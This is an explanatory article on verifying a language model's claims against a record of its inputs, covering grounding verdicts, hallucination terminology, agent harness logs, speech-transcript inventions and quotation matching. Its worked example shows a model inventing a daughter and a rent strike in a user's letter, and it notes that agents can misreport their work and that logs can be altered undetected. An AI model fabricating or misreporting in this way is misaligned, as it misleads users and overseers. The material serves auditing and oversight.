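# Checking a language model's claims against the record of what it was given

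## What it means for a claim to be in the source record

A language model sometimes includes information in its output that it was not given. It may attribute a sentence to a report that does not contain it, or claim to have run a test that it never ran. When writing on someone's behalf, it may mention a family that the person never told it about. One way to catch such content is to compare each statement in the output with a record of what the model received. This requires no access to the model's internals and often little knowledge of the subject. It does require terms with fixed meanings, because showing that the model made a claim up takes more evidence than showing that the claim is absent from the record.

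Take an invented case. A tenant signs up for a writing assistant and fills in three lines:

- Name: Ruth Amsel
- Home: rented flat in Leeds
- Work: school librarian

She then types a few lines of her own. Her boiler stopped on 3 March. Her landlord texted "An engineer will call on Friday", and nobody came that Friday. She is still paying her rent, means to go on paying it, and would like a letter asking for the repair. The model's letter includes this passage:

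> You texted me, "An engineer will call on Friday." No engineer turned up that day. I am holding back April's rent until the boiler works. My daughter's asthma has been worse since the heating went off.

The quotation is correct, and "No engineer turned up that day" is a fair paraphrase of Ruth's account. The sentence about rent contradicts her. The daughter appears in neither the form nor the messages.

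The *source record* is everything the model had or received while it produced the letter: the form, Ruth's messages, and any instructions from the company that runs the assistant. In other settings it also includes documents, stored memory, and results from tools the model called.

A *claim* is one checkable statement taken from the output. The asthma sentence contains at least three (Ruth has a daughter, the daughter has asthma, the asthma has got worse). A claim also has to make sense on its own. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give the example of a chatbot's answer, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check this until they rewrite it to say that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out.

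A claim is *grounded* if the source record supports it, whether or not it is true of the world. Support reaches further than wording. In the Harrison example the source paragraph gives his date of birth and the month of the album's release but not his age, and Rashkin and colleagues accept the claim because a reader can work the age out. (Testing claims that depart from the source's wording takes methods of its own.)

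A claim is *absent* if a stated search of the record does not find it. Absence is an observation that anyone with the same record can repeat. A claim is *fabricated* if the model invented it and presented it as if it had a basis. Calling a claim fabricated is an inference about where it came from, and absence alone does not prove it. For example, Ruth might have mentioned a daughter in an earlier session that was given to the model but left out of the stored record.

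### Grounded is not the same as true

The two properties come apart in both directions.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Ruth typed that the boiler stopped on 3 March, and it did. | Ruth typed 3 March but misremembered. The boiler stopped on the 4th. |
| **Not grounded** | Ruth never mentioned a daughter, but she has one, and the girl has asthma. | Ruth has no children. |

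Checking a claim against the record can show whether the claim is in the record, but not whether it is true. A letter with Ruth's mistaken date passes, and the asthma sentence fails even if it is right. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. That answer fails the check even though 1998 is the correct year.

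How often an unsupported claim is true depends on who wrote it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compared five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from the neural systems of the day and one from the BBC's own journalists. Three annotators marked any words in each summary that the article did not support. They unanimously found such words in between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries and in 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists knew things that the article left out, and the researchers presumed their sentences to be factual, but more than 90% of the machines' additions were wrong. That last figure is probably a little high, because an unsupported summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed that it was, and the systems tested have long since been replaced.

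The main reason to test for groundedness is that the test is feasible. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark, that judging factual correctness requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. To test for groundedness, a checker needs only the source record as a reference. For some outputs, such as the letter Ruth has to sign, fidelity to the record is also what the user wants. But the test doesn't catch errors in the record itself, so someone has to judge the quality of the source separately.

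### The verdicts a checker needs

Five verdicts cover the cases that come up.

- Supported: the record contains the claim, or a careful reader would infer it from what is there. "No engineer turned up that day" qualifies.
- Partly supported: one part of the claim has support and another does not. An example would be "The boiler, which heats the whole building, stopped on 3 March."
- Contradicted: something in the record cannot be true if the claim is. The sentence about holding back rent falls here.
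- Absent: a stated search found nothing for the claim and nothing against it, as with the daughter.
- Undetermined: the surviving record can neither support nor refute the claim. Suppose Ruth had uploaded her tenancy agreement and the company kept the file's name but not its text. A sentence in the letter about the agreement's deadline for repairs would then be undetermined.

Whether a claim is absent from the record or undetermined depends on the state of the record. If the messages are complete and never mention a daughter, she is absent. If the relevant text is missing, or two parts of the record conflict and neither is more credible, the claim is undetermined. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that a claim nobody can evaluate be labeled "unknown" or "ambiguous" rather than automatically labeled a "hallucination". They also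 want the checker to preserve hedges, since "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true".

A plain yes or no would be quicker, but both answers leave out information. For example, *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a method for tracing unsupported content through several steps of generation, uses the "no" verdict "Not Fully Supported" for claims that the source contradicts, only weakly implies, or does not address. The claims about Ruth's rent and her daughter would get the same label, even though the first can be corrected from her own messages and the second requires asking her. VeriTrail partly makes up for this by returning the evidence it selected along with the verdict, so that a reader can tell these cases apart.

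The information lost in a "yes" is less obvious. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial systems a paragraph from an invented company's quarterly report, which put total revenue at $847.2 million, and asked for the revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One system repeated the figure, and another also quoted the words around it. A third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which rests on the unstated assumption that the user meant total revenue. All four answers count as supported, but they don't deserve the same scrutiny.

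Sarkar and colleagues propose a taxonomy of *support relations*, the different ways a source can back a statement. Their candidates are direct quotation, paraphrase, deductive support, inductive support, and support that depends on an extra assumption. For example, given the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", a model can answer "What did the cat sit on?" with a quotation. The claim that the cat is able to sit is a deduction. The claim that an animal sat on the mat depends on the assumption that a cat is an animal, which is harmless here, but such assumptions aren't always harmless. If a model is asked "Is Acme doing well?" about the quarterly report, its answer depends on what "doing well" means, which the report can't settle.

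This is still a proposal. Sarkar and colleagues describe the annotation study that would test whether people can tell the relations apart reliably, and they concede that the category of assumption-dependent support could grow without limit, because almost any inference can be said to need an unstated premise. For now the relation seems most useful as a note beside the verdict "supported". For example, a reviewer who reads "supported, by quotation" knows to look for the words in the source, and one who reads "supported, if revenue means total revenue" knows which assumption to question.

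Finer labels somewhat reduce agreement between judges. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with LLM judges, which are language models used to decide whether a source supports a claim. Both judged material from 45 submissions to a shared evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and they disagreed mainly over partial support. Splitting compound claims before judging them should reduce the number of partial-support cases. For example, the sentence about the boiler becomes one supported claim (it stopped on 3 March) and one absent claim (it heats the whole building).

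### Hallucination, intrinsic and extrinsic

Most of these faults are usually called hallucinations, but that term is too broad for this purpose. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for fluent output that is factually incorrect, unsupported, or unfaithful to its context. By that definition, a wrong date copied faithfully from Ruth's message and a rent strike she never planned are both hallucinations.

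*Closed-domain hallucination* is a narrower term, which Metropolitansky and Larson define as unsupported content that a model generates despite instructions to keep to the source material. If Ruth had asked for a short story about a tenant, the daughter would not be a fault. But a request for a letter in her name, based on facts she supplied, implies much the same restriction.

Liu and colleagues show how much turns on such background choices. Give a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, ask where he lives, and suppose it answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation may call that a hallucination, because it conflicts with the passage. A researcher who works on general question answering may not, because it is true. Their remedy is to make every evaluation declare a reference world $W$ (whatever counts as the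 truth for the task), a view (the part of that world relevant to the input) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source wins when two disagree). A function then gives each claim $c$, for an input $x$, one of three values:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. For a check against the record, $W$ is the source record, and the policy is that the record overrides outside knowledge.

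Even then, people can disagree about Ruth's letter. The rent claim is false according to the record, so it counts as a hallucination. The asthma claim is unknown, so it doesn't count unless the evaluator assumes the record is complete and treats anything missing from it as false. Maynez and colleagues count any unsupported wording as hallucination, which includes both claims. Evaluators can avoid choosing between these definitions by reporting "contradicted" and "absent" claims separately.

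Research on summarisation has two terms for roughly this difference. An *intrinsic* error conflicts with the source, and an *extrinsic* error adds something to it. Maynez and colleagues used the terms slightly differently, counting any misuse of material from the document as intrinsic. For example, one system was given an article that mentioned both Sadiq Khan and the mayoralty but did not confirm that he had held the office, and it called him a "former London mayor". They class this error as intrinsic, but under the five verdicts above the claim would be absent, because nothing in the article rules it out.

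Several recent papers cause more confusion by giving "extrinsic" another meaning. Bang and colleagues apply it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and *The Map of Misbelief* also ties it to training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it to output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Bang and colleagues also widen "intrinsic" to cover content the input does not support as well as content it contradicts. Under that definition, Ruth's daughter, a textbook extrinsic error in the older sense, could count as intrinsic.

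The older sense is better for work with a source record. In that sense, intrinsic means in conflict with the record, extrinsic means added to it, and a claim that is wrong about the world is called false. It is also more practical, because a checker can obtain the record but can seldom inspect the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that benchmarks in the newer sense use Wikipedia as a stand-in for what a model learned, and calls the approximation imperfect for long texts. The label "context fabrication" also needs care. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, use it for content that goes beyond the prompt's examples or the retrieved material. The checker observes only that the content goes beyond its source, while the word "fabrication" adds a conclusion about its origin.

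Liu and colleagues trace "hallucination" in this sense to work on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the text it was supposed to translate. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues applied the idea to summarisation and argued that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) echoed this view. Rashkin and colleagues asked whether the system can point to a passage that supports its statement, rather than what the model had added. Under their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, a statement s passes if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the passage, with a level of confidence chosen beforehand. They chose not to judge whether s is true, and left the quality of P to other measures.

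### Measuring agreement between judges

A checker also makes mistakes, and four standard measures describe them. Here, a claim is flagged when the checker labels it unsupported, and a careful human's labels are the reference.

- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really do lack support.
- Recall is the share of all unsupported claims that the checker flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, and it is high only when both are.
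- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce, $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if each judge gave out labels at random in their usual proportions.

Suppose a human finds that 10 of 100 claims lack support, and the checker flags 12, including 8 of those 10. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. The checker and the human agree on 94 of the 100 claims, but kappa is only 0.69, because two judges flagging claims at random at those rates would agree on about 80.

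## Assembling the record of what the model was given

A check against the record depends on the record being complete. If the model also had notes from an earlier session with Ruth, but a reviewer has only her messages from March, even a careful search for mentions of the daughter will miss any in those notes.

A record can also include material the model never received. If Ruth uploads a forty-page tenancy agreement and the software passes on only the first ten pages, a reviewer with the whole file may mark a sentence about page thirty as supported, even though the model could only have guessed what was on that page.

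So the record has to be collected before anyone searches it, ideally while the work is still going on, because some of the files last only a day. The more gaps the record has, the less a claim's absence from it counts as evidence of fabrication.

### The log, the model's input and the machine

A model working as an *agent* acts through tools, such as a file editor or a command line. The software that runs it, the *harness*, sends the model its input, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and writes a *transcript log*, which stores the messages, tool calls and tool results from one session in order. The log usually matches what the model received and what happened on the machine, but any of the three can differ from the others.

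Suppose an agent runs a test that fails, but a bug in the harness turns the result into a pass before the model sees it. The model will then report that the test passed. That claim is false about what happened on the machine, but it is grounded, because the source record consists of what the model received. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the logs that coding agents leave behind, created this case deliberately. It also found a milder, unplanned one, in which a harness called cline cut seven long tool results before sending them to the model but kept the full text in its log. Anyone checking a claim against that log could find support in text the model never received.

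Checking groundedness requires recovering the model's input. The state of the machine matters when a claim is about what the agent did, since an agent can misreport its work even when every file is correct.

### The inputs, in order of collection

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, mapped where the agent OpenClaw keeps its inputs. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and reach through apps such as Telegram. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, saved an image of the disk after each, and compared consecutive images to see which files had changed. Nearly everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Other products store their inputs elsewhere, but the same kinds of input recur.

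1. System prompt: the standing instructions the model receives before any conversation. OpenClaw assembles it from several text files and does not reliably keep the assembled version. Its session index may list which files went in and how many characters each contributed, but that list can disappear or describe only the latest state, and it leaves out the full tool descriptions. The agent itself deletes one of the set-up files after first use.

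2. Onboarding answers: what the user supplied at sign-up, such as Ruth's three lines. Together with the system prompt, profile facts and memory files they make up the *onboarding record*. Services tend to overwrite old answers when a user edits them. OpenClaw keeps a profile file with details such as the user's time zone and current projects, and the file grows as the agent learns more. A copy taken today may therefore contain facts that the model lacked in March.

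3. Memory files: notes carried from one session to the next. OpenClaw adds to a dated file each day, instructs the agent to read the two most recent at the start of a session, and inserts a separate curated file into the system prompt. Later edits replace earlier text. An investigator can recover an old version if the agent read or edited the file during a session, because the transcript holds what it read or wrote, but a change the user made directly in a text editor leaves no such trace. Models write many of these notes themselves, so a note is not proof that the user said anything.

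4. Attachments, in the form the model received. OpenClaw saves each upload and puts a note of its location in the transcript. That preserves the original, but the software may have extracted the text from a PDF, shrunk an image or transcribed a voice message before the model got it. The converted version is the input, and it is easily lost because nobody thinks of it as a file.

5. Retrieved passages: text that a search pulls from a larger collection and places in front of the model. OpenClaw splits its memory files into chunks and searches them by meaning. Because the collection changes, running the same search a month later may return different passages. The only safe copy is the text inserted at the time.

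6. Tool results. OpenClaw logs each call and its result as a pair with a shared identifier, a time and an error flag. For a shell command it may add the exit code, a number that a program returns on finishing to signal success or failure. Results go missing when a harness shortens them, which can happen on the way to the model or on the way to the log. A log can also end with a result that never went back to the model, because the run stopped first.

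7. Messages from other agents. An agent can hand part of a job to a *sub-agent*, which works in a session of its own. The parent's transcript contains the task it set and a summary of the result, and the sub-agent's transcript is a separate file that people forget to collect. In some systems there is nothing to collect. Gruber and Hilgert cite a forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents, which found no lasting log of what the agents told one another.

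8. Summaries that replaced earlier text. A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its *context window*. When a long session fills the window, the harness swaps older messages for a summary, and OpenClaw marks the place in the transcript with a "compaction" entry. From that point the model works from the summary. If Ruth wrote 3 March and the summary turned it into 13 March, a letter with the wrong date agrees with what the model had and contradicts what Ruth wrote. A reviewer needs both texts to see where the error came in. The summary itself can also go missing: in one set of Dai and colleagues' runs, a harness called aider held four of them in working memory and never saved them.

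### Cross-checking the files on one machine

Gruber and Hilgert also show how to check some of these files against others. OpenClaw writes a session file for each conversation and a log of events across the whole program. Both contain the identifiers of tool calls, so an investigator can list the calls in the log and look for each one in the session file. They suggest that if a call appears only in the log, somebody may have tampered with the session file. The comparison has to happen quickly, because OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up.

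The folder is a more complete guide to the transcripts than the index. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but keeps the file, adding the time of deletion to its name. The clean-up settings can also remove a sub-agent's entry from the index while leaving its transcript on the disk. The call in the parent's session that started the sub-agent gives the identifier needed to find the transcript. A separate register of sub-agent runs can also help, but by default its entries expire an hour after creation.

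In sub-agent transcripts, the parent agent's instructions are labeled "user" because the parent agent occupies the user's position in that session. A reviewer who trusts this label when checking claims about Ruth would attribute to her requests that another copy of the model wrote. Scheduled tasks cause a related problem because they can run in their own session files, where an action may have no earlier request from a person.

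OpenClaw's backup copies of its configuration include the time of the last edit. If the settings have changed since a given moment, the latest backup from before that moment best approximates what they were.

These comparisons can miss a call that OpenClaw never wrote down, because the same program produces both the session file and the event log, and the two would still agree. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean tampering either, since harnesses also drop entries through ordinary faults. Gruber and Hilgert examined only the disk, for one version on one operating system, and they describe the code as changing rapidly, so the map will also go out of date. Even with fixed settings, they couldn't get the agent to behave identically twice. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, so a reviewer who checked only one of those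 places could wrongly conclude that it had done nothing.

### Comparing harness logs with an independent one

The direct way to find out what a harness's log leaves out is to keep a second log that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues did this for five coding harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. They ran each harness on fourteen programming tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run, using models from three companies (the third company's model was used with only three of the five harnesses in the main comparison). A program placed between harness and model copied every request and reply. Another recorder logged each process that started on the machine and each file that changed. The researchers call the combined record the *ledger*.

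They then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Items found only in the ledger were omissions, and items found only in the log were ones the harness had added or altered.

Of 365 logs that nobody had interfered with, 33 (about 9%) would have misled a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these in 84 logs, aider produced two in 84, and the other three harnesses produced none in 197. Smaller discrepancies appeared in nearly every log from SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent and cline, but in few of aider's and none of opencode's. Most were bookkeeping differences, such as a final tool result that was in the log but never reached the model.

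SWE-agent can handle only one tool call at a time. If a reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and tells the model to send just one, but it leaves both the reply and the rejection out of the log. It handles calls with an unrecognised argument the same way. The saved logs omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent, leaving gaps in 19 of 28 runs. The automatic comparison flagged only 15 of those 19, so the total of 33 is somewhat low.

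An incomplete log can lead a checker to accuse the model falsely. Suppose the agent's final report includes the sentence "The system rejected my first reply, so I sent the commands one at a time." The sentence is true, and the model had received the rejection, but SWE-agent's log would contain no trace of it and no sign that anything was missing.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, then showed readers altered and clean copies and asked whether each had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% of the altered copies and 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

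A digital seal, usually a *hash chain*, does not solve it either. Each entry in the chain carries a code computed from the entry before it, so any later edit breaks the sequence. The researchers added a hash chain to aider and then made aider write false logs in 28 runs. The chain passed verification every time, because it protects whatever the harness wrote, true or false. They also read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a log an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

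The ledger did much better, exposing 64 of 66 alterations on 84 runs with GPT-5.5, for which the researchers had fixed the rules of comparison beforehand. It raised no false alarms on the 84 clean logs, although it did detect SWE-agent's real omissions. In an earlier test on a different set of logs, it exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but the false-alarm rate from that test is harder to trust. With only the exceptions named in advance, the ledger would have flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. That number fell to one only after the researchers read some of those logs and added more exceptions.

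They also tried to defeat their own method by having a language model that knew the rules add 100 false entries to different logs, in two rounds of 50. The original rules caught all 65 entries with newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine passage from the same log. A one-line fix made after the first round caught all 50 entries in the second.

In the test-result case described earlier, the harness gave the same false results to the model and the log. The copy of the model's traffic contained them too, but the recorder on the machine had kept the real exit codes, which exposed all 11 cases. This is a good reason to record at both points. Even then, the ledger doesn't hold the text of a final tool result that never went back to the model, and it depends on the honesty of whoever operates it. For the 84 runs, the researchers could compare the operator's copy with the model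 provider's, and all 708 calls matched exactly. In later runs with cline and opencode, however, the provider returned copies of fewer than three-quarters of the calls, so it isn't safe to rely on getting them afterwards.

### Speech: when the record is itself a model's output

If Ruth had dictated her message, a speech-recognition model would have produced the text in the log. The recording would then be the source, and the transcript would be a series of claims about it.

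In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often such a transcript contains words that nobody said. They took 13,140 short recordings from interviews, about 40% of them with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023 they ran the recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Invented text tended to differ between runs, so they transcribed every recording twice and reviewed by hand the places where the two versions disagreed and ran longer than the real speech.

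Whisper added invented phrases or sentences to the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the comparison missed inventions that came out the same both times. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, made-up names and illnesses, or a fake web address. In one recording, a speaker retells a story in which a father climbs a tree to rescue "little Fluffy", and Whisper added the sentence "That's my daughter" to the transcript.

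An error like that in the transcript of Ruth's dictation would change the verdict on her letter. A reviewer who had only the transcript would find support for the claim that she has a daughter and pass it, even though the claim isn't in the recording.

Recordings with long pauses need the most care. Invented text appeared for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the other recordings. It was more likely when a larger share of the recording contained no voice.

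When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, it invented text for only 12. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented none on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because they had selected the 187 recordings on which Whisper had failed, which excluded any recording on which only a rival failed.

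Newer results show the fault in other systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several speech models on files containing only noise, where the correct output is no text. Four models, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 36% of the files. The paper's proposed system did so for 4.5%.

Whisper itself still does this. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested it on sounds without speech, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) quotes a 2025 result in which the large-v3 version did this on 40.3% of such inputs. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 86.88% for the same version on another collection of non-speech audio, and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse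 AutoEncoders*, 2026). The gap between 40.3% and 86.88% shows that the rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds. None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary conversation, where Whisper has real words to work from.

A reviewer without time to listen to the whole recording can transcribe it again with a different system and listen to the passages where the two transcripts differ. The second system should not be related to the first. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Distil-Whisper, for example, was trained on Whisper's transcripts, so it may have picked up the same faults. The 2025 investigation also compiled a list of the phrases Whisper invents most often, and searching the transcript for them is a quick first check.

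A transcript can also have the right words and still mislead. In Heber City, Utah, an AI program wrote a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. A sergeant explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the body-camera and report-writing software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) places the incident in December 2025. The department was testing two report-writing programs, and neither outlet makes clear which one wrote the report. If the transcript reproduced the film's dialogue correctly, a reviewer who searched it for the frog would have found a match, and would have needed speaker labels or the recording itself to tell that the voices came from a film.

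### What to retain, and how to state a gap

The table lists what to save for each piece of work. Times should include the time zone, because the harness, the tools and the user's phone may use different ones.

| Keep | Note with it |
|---|---|
| System prompt as sent, including tool descriptions | Time sent; model and harness versions |
| Sign-up answers and profile | Date of each version; who entered it |
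| Memory files as they stood when the session began | Date and author of each entry, whether person or model |
| Attachments, both the original and what the model received | Conversion software and version; anything cut |
| Retrieved passages, word for word | Search terms; source document and its version |
| Tool calls and results, including refused calls | Identifier, start and end times, exit code; full and shortened forms |
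| Full transcripts of sub-agents and scheduled tasks | Session identifier; which agent or schedule started each |
| Summaries, and the messages they replaced | The point in the session where each took over |
| Audio recordings and their transcripts | Speech-recognition system and version; speaker labels |
| A copy of every request to the model and every reply, made outside the harness | Time; the provider's identifier for the call |

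If you can manage only one of these, the last is the most useful because the requests contain most of the other inputs in the form the model received. It need not take up much space. For the runs with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues put the necessary size at 1.08 times the size of the logs being examined, although their own storage method used 2.78 times the size of the logs.

Some gaps will remain, and they belong beside the verdicts they affect. A useful note names the missing item, the period it covers, the reason if anyone knows it, and the claims that depend on it. For Ruth's letter it might read:

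> The search covered the sign-up form and all messages from 4 to 6 March, exported on 7 March. The text of the tenancy agreement is missing because the service kept only the file name. It is unknown whether the service gave the model notes from earlier sessions. Claims about the agreement and about Ruth's family are undetermined.

The note separates "missing" from "unknown" because they call for different responses. The company can ask Ruth for another copy of the agreement, but only its engineers can find out whether the model received notes from earlier sessions. If they confirm that it received none, the verdict on the daughter changes from undetermined to absent.

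## Checking quotations: are the words there, and do they support the claim?

Quotations are the best claims to check first because a program can search the record for their exact words without interpreting them. The search establishes that the words are in the record, but not that they support the claim beside them. Recent models are much worse at choosing quotations that support their claims than at copying the words accurately.

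### The search, step by step

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied medical answers that quote their sources. Much of the procedure below comes from the matching rules they published. In the examples, Ruth has sent the company another copy of her tenancy agreement, and the model's next letter quotes from it.

1. Extract the quotation. Save the quoted words together with the speaker, the source and page that the output names, and the sentence that the quotation is there to support. Include indented passages, which often have no quotation marks, and skip titles. A fixed format for quotations makes this easier, but models don't always keep to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 often worked its quoted evidence into the answer itself, against its instructions.

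2. Normalise both texts. Two copies of a sentence can differ in ways that don't matter, such as curly and straight quotation marks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues convert characters to a standard form and change capitals to lower case. They replace curly quotation marks and the various dashes with plain ones, reduce each run of spaces to one, and strip out reference markers, list bullets and table markup. This can make a large difference. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 44.8% matched the source character for character, and another 23.9% matched only after normalisation. Don't delete all the punctuation, though, or "1.5 months" will turn into "15 months".

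3. Search for an exact match, and make the search respect word boundaries. Otherwise the quotation "able to pay the rent" will match a source that reads "unable to pay the rent".

4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and search for the pieces. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept the quotation if the pieces occur in the source in their original order. They ignore pieces shorter than ten characters and require at least two longer ones.

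5. If there is still no match, look for the most similar passage and compare the two versions word by word.

6. Confirm the speaker and the location. "An engineer will call on Friday" is in the record, in a message from Ruth that quotes her landlord. If the letter had attributed those words to a letting agent, the search would still have found them.

The ellipsis rule can accept a misleading quotation because it checks that the pieces appear in order but not what was left out between them. If an agreement reads "The landlord is not responsible for damage by pests", the quotation "The landlord is … responsible for damage by pests" passes. The rule also skips pieces shorter than ten characters, so "The landlord … never … pays for repairs" can pass even if "never" is nowhere in the agreement. These gaps hardly affect the study's results, since the rule accounts for at most 7.3% of any model's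 quotations. For a contract or a news story, the program should print the omitted words so that a person can read them.

The search should also leave out the model's earlier replies. If the model invented a quotation in its first draft, a search of the whole conversation will find the quotation in that draft.

Finally, the check should cover the whole record, not only the place that the output cites, so that it can distinguish a correct quotation with the wrong section number from an invented one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept a quotation only if it occurs in the cited section, so both fail in the same way. Their rule makes sense for a reader who will open only that section.

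| Result of the search | What to record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, right speaker and place | Verbatim match | Judge whether they support the claim |
| Same words, different speaker or place | Verbatim match, wrong attribution | Correct the attribution |
| All the pieces in order, with words left out | Match with omissions | Read the omitted words |
| A similar passage | Misquotation, with both versions | Restore the source's wording, then judge support |
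| Nothing similar | Absent, with a list of what the search covered | Ask where the quotation came from |

The last row stops at "absent" because the words may be a correct quotation from a document outside the record.

### Scoring a near match

Step 5 needs a measure of similarity. A common choice is SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library. It finds the longest run of tokens that two texts share, then looks for more shared runs on either side of it. A token can be a word or a single character, and the examples here use words. The similarity ratio is

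$$\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the two texts, counted in tokens, and $M$ is how many tokens match. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose Ruth's agreement contains this 20-word clause:

> The landlord will repair any fault in the heating within 14 days of receiving a written report from the tenant.

The letter quotes it with "28" in place of "14". Nineteen of the 20 words in each text match, so the score is 38/40, or 0.95. If the letter had kept "14" but replaced "receiving" with "getting", the score would also be 0.95, although that change would make no difference to Ruth.

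Now take a 19-word clause:

> The landlord is responsible for the cost of any repair to the boiler that the tenant reports in writing.

The letter quotes the clause as "The landlord is not responsible" but is otherwise correct. All 19 words of the clause match, and the two texts total 39 words, so the score is 38/39, or 0.97. This quotation reverses the clause's meaning but scores higher than the one with "getting", because inserting a word adds one unmatched token, while replacing a word leaves one in each text.

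Replacing $r$ words of an $n$-word quotation gives a score of $1 - r/n$. With a threshold of 0.9, a 100-word quotation with ten wrong words passes, but a five-word quotation with one wrong word fails. No threshold can separate harmless changes from serious ones, because the score depends only on how many words changed. It is safer to list the differences and have a person check any that involve a negation, a number, a name, or a word such as "must" or "may".

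The third example goes wrong in the other direction. The letter quotes 20 words perfectly, but the program compares them with the whole 200-word passage they come from. The score is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts, which is 40/220, or 0.18. The 180 unquoted words lower the score. A perfect quotation of $q$ words from a passage of $p$ words can score at most $2q/(q+p)$.

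To fix this, the program can compare the quotation with each *window*, a stretch of the source about as long as the quotation. A 200-word passage contains 181 windows of 20 words. The program scores each one and keeps the highest score, which here is 1.00. It should also try slightly shorter and longer windows, in case the model dropped or added words. The quotation with "not" in it scores 0.95 against the best 20-word window of a longer text and 0.97 against the best 19-word window.

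So the score is good for finding the passage a person should look at, but a quotation should count as accurate only if it matches the source exactly after normalisation.

### Two published thresholds

Comparing a quotation with a whole passage is an easy mistake to make. *Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) presents B1ade-1B, a small model that answers questions from retrieved passages, and includes code for measuring how accurately it quotes them. The code uses SequenceMatcher to compare each quotation with each entire passage and keeps the highest ratio. It labels the quotation "exact" if that ratio is 0.8 or more, and "partial" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8. The paper describes anything lower as inaccurate or fabricated.

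By the formula above, a perfect 20-word quotation scores at least 0.8 only if the passage has 30 words or fewer, and at least 0.5 only if it has 60 or fewer. If the passage is longer than 60 words, the code puts a perfect quotation in the same class as a fabricated one. The code is also too lenient with very short passages. If the passage is exactly as long as the quotation, a 20-word quotation with four wrong words counts as "exact".

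Subramanian and colleagues report that 494 of B1ade-1B's 1,274 quotations (38.8%) were accurate, compared with 49.2% for a Qwen model and 35.8% for a Llama model. If they ran the code as printed, these figures depend on the length of the passages as well as on how accurately the models copied, so they can't be used as misquotation rates.

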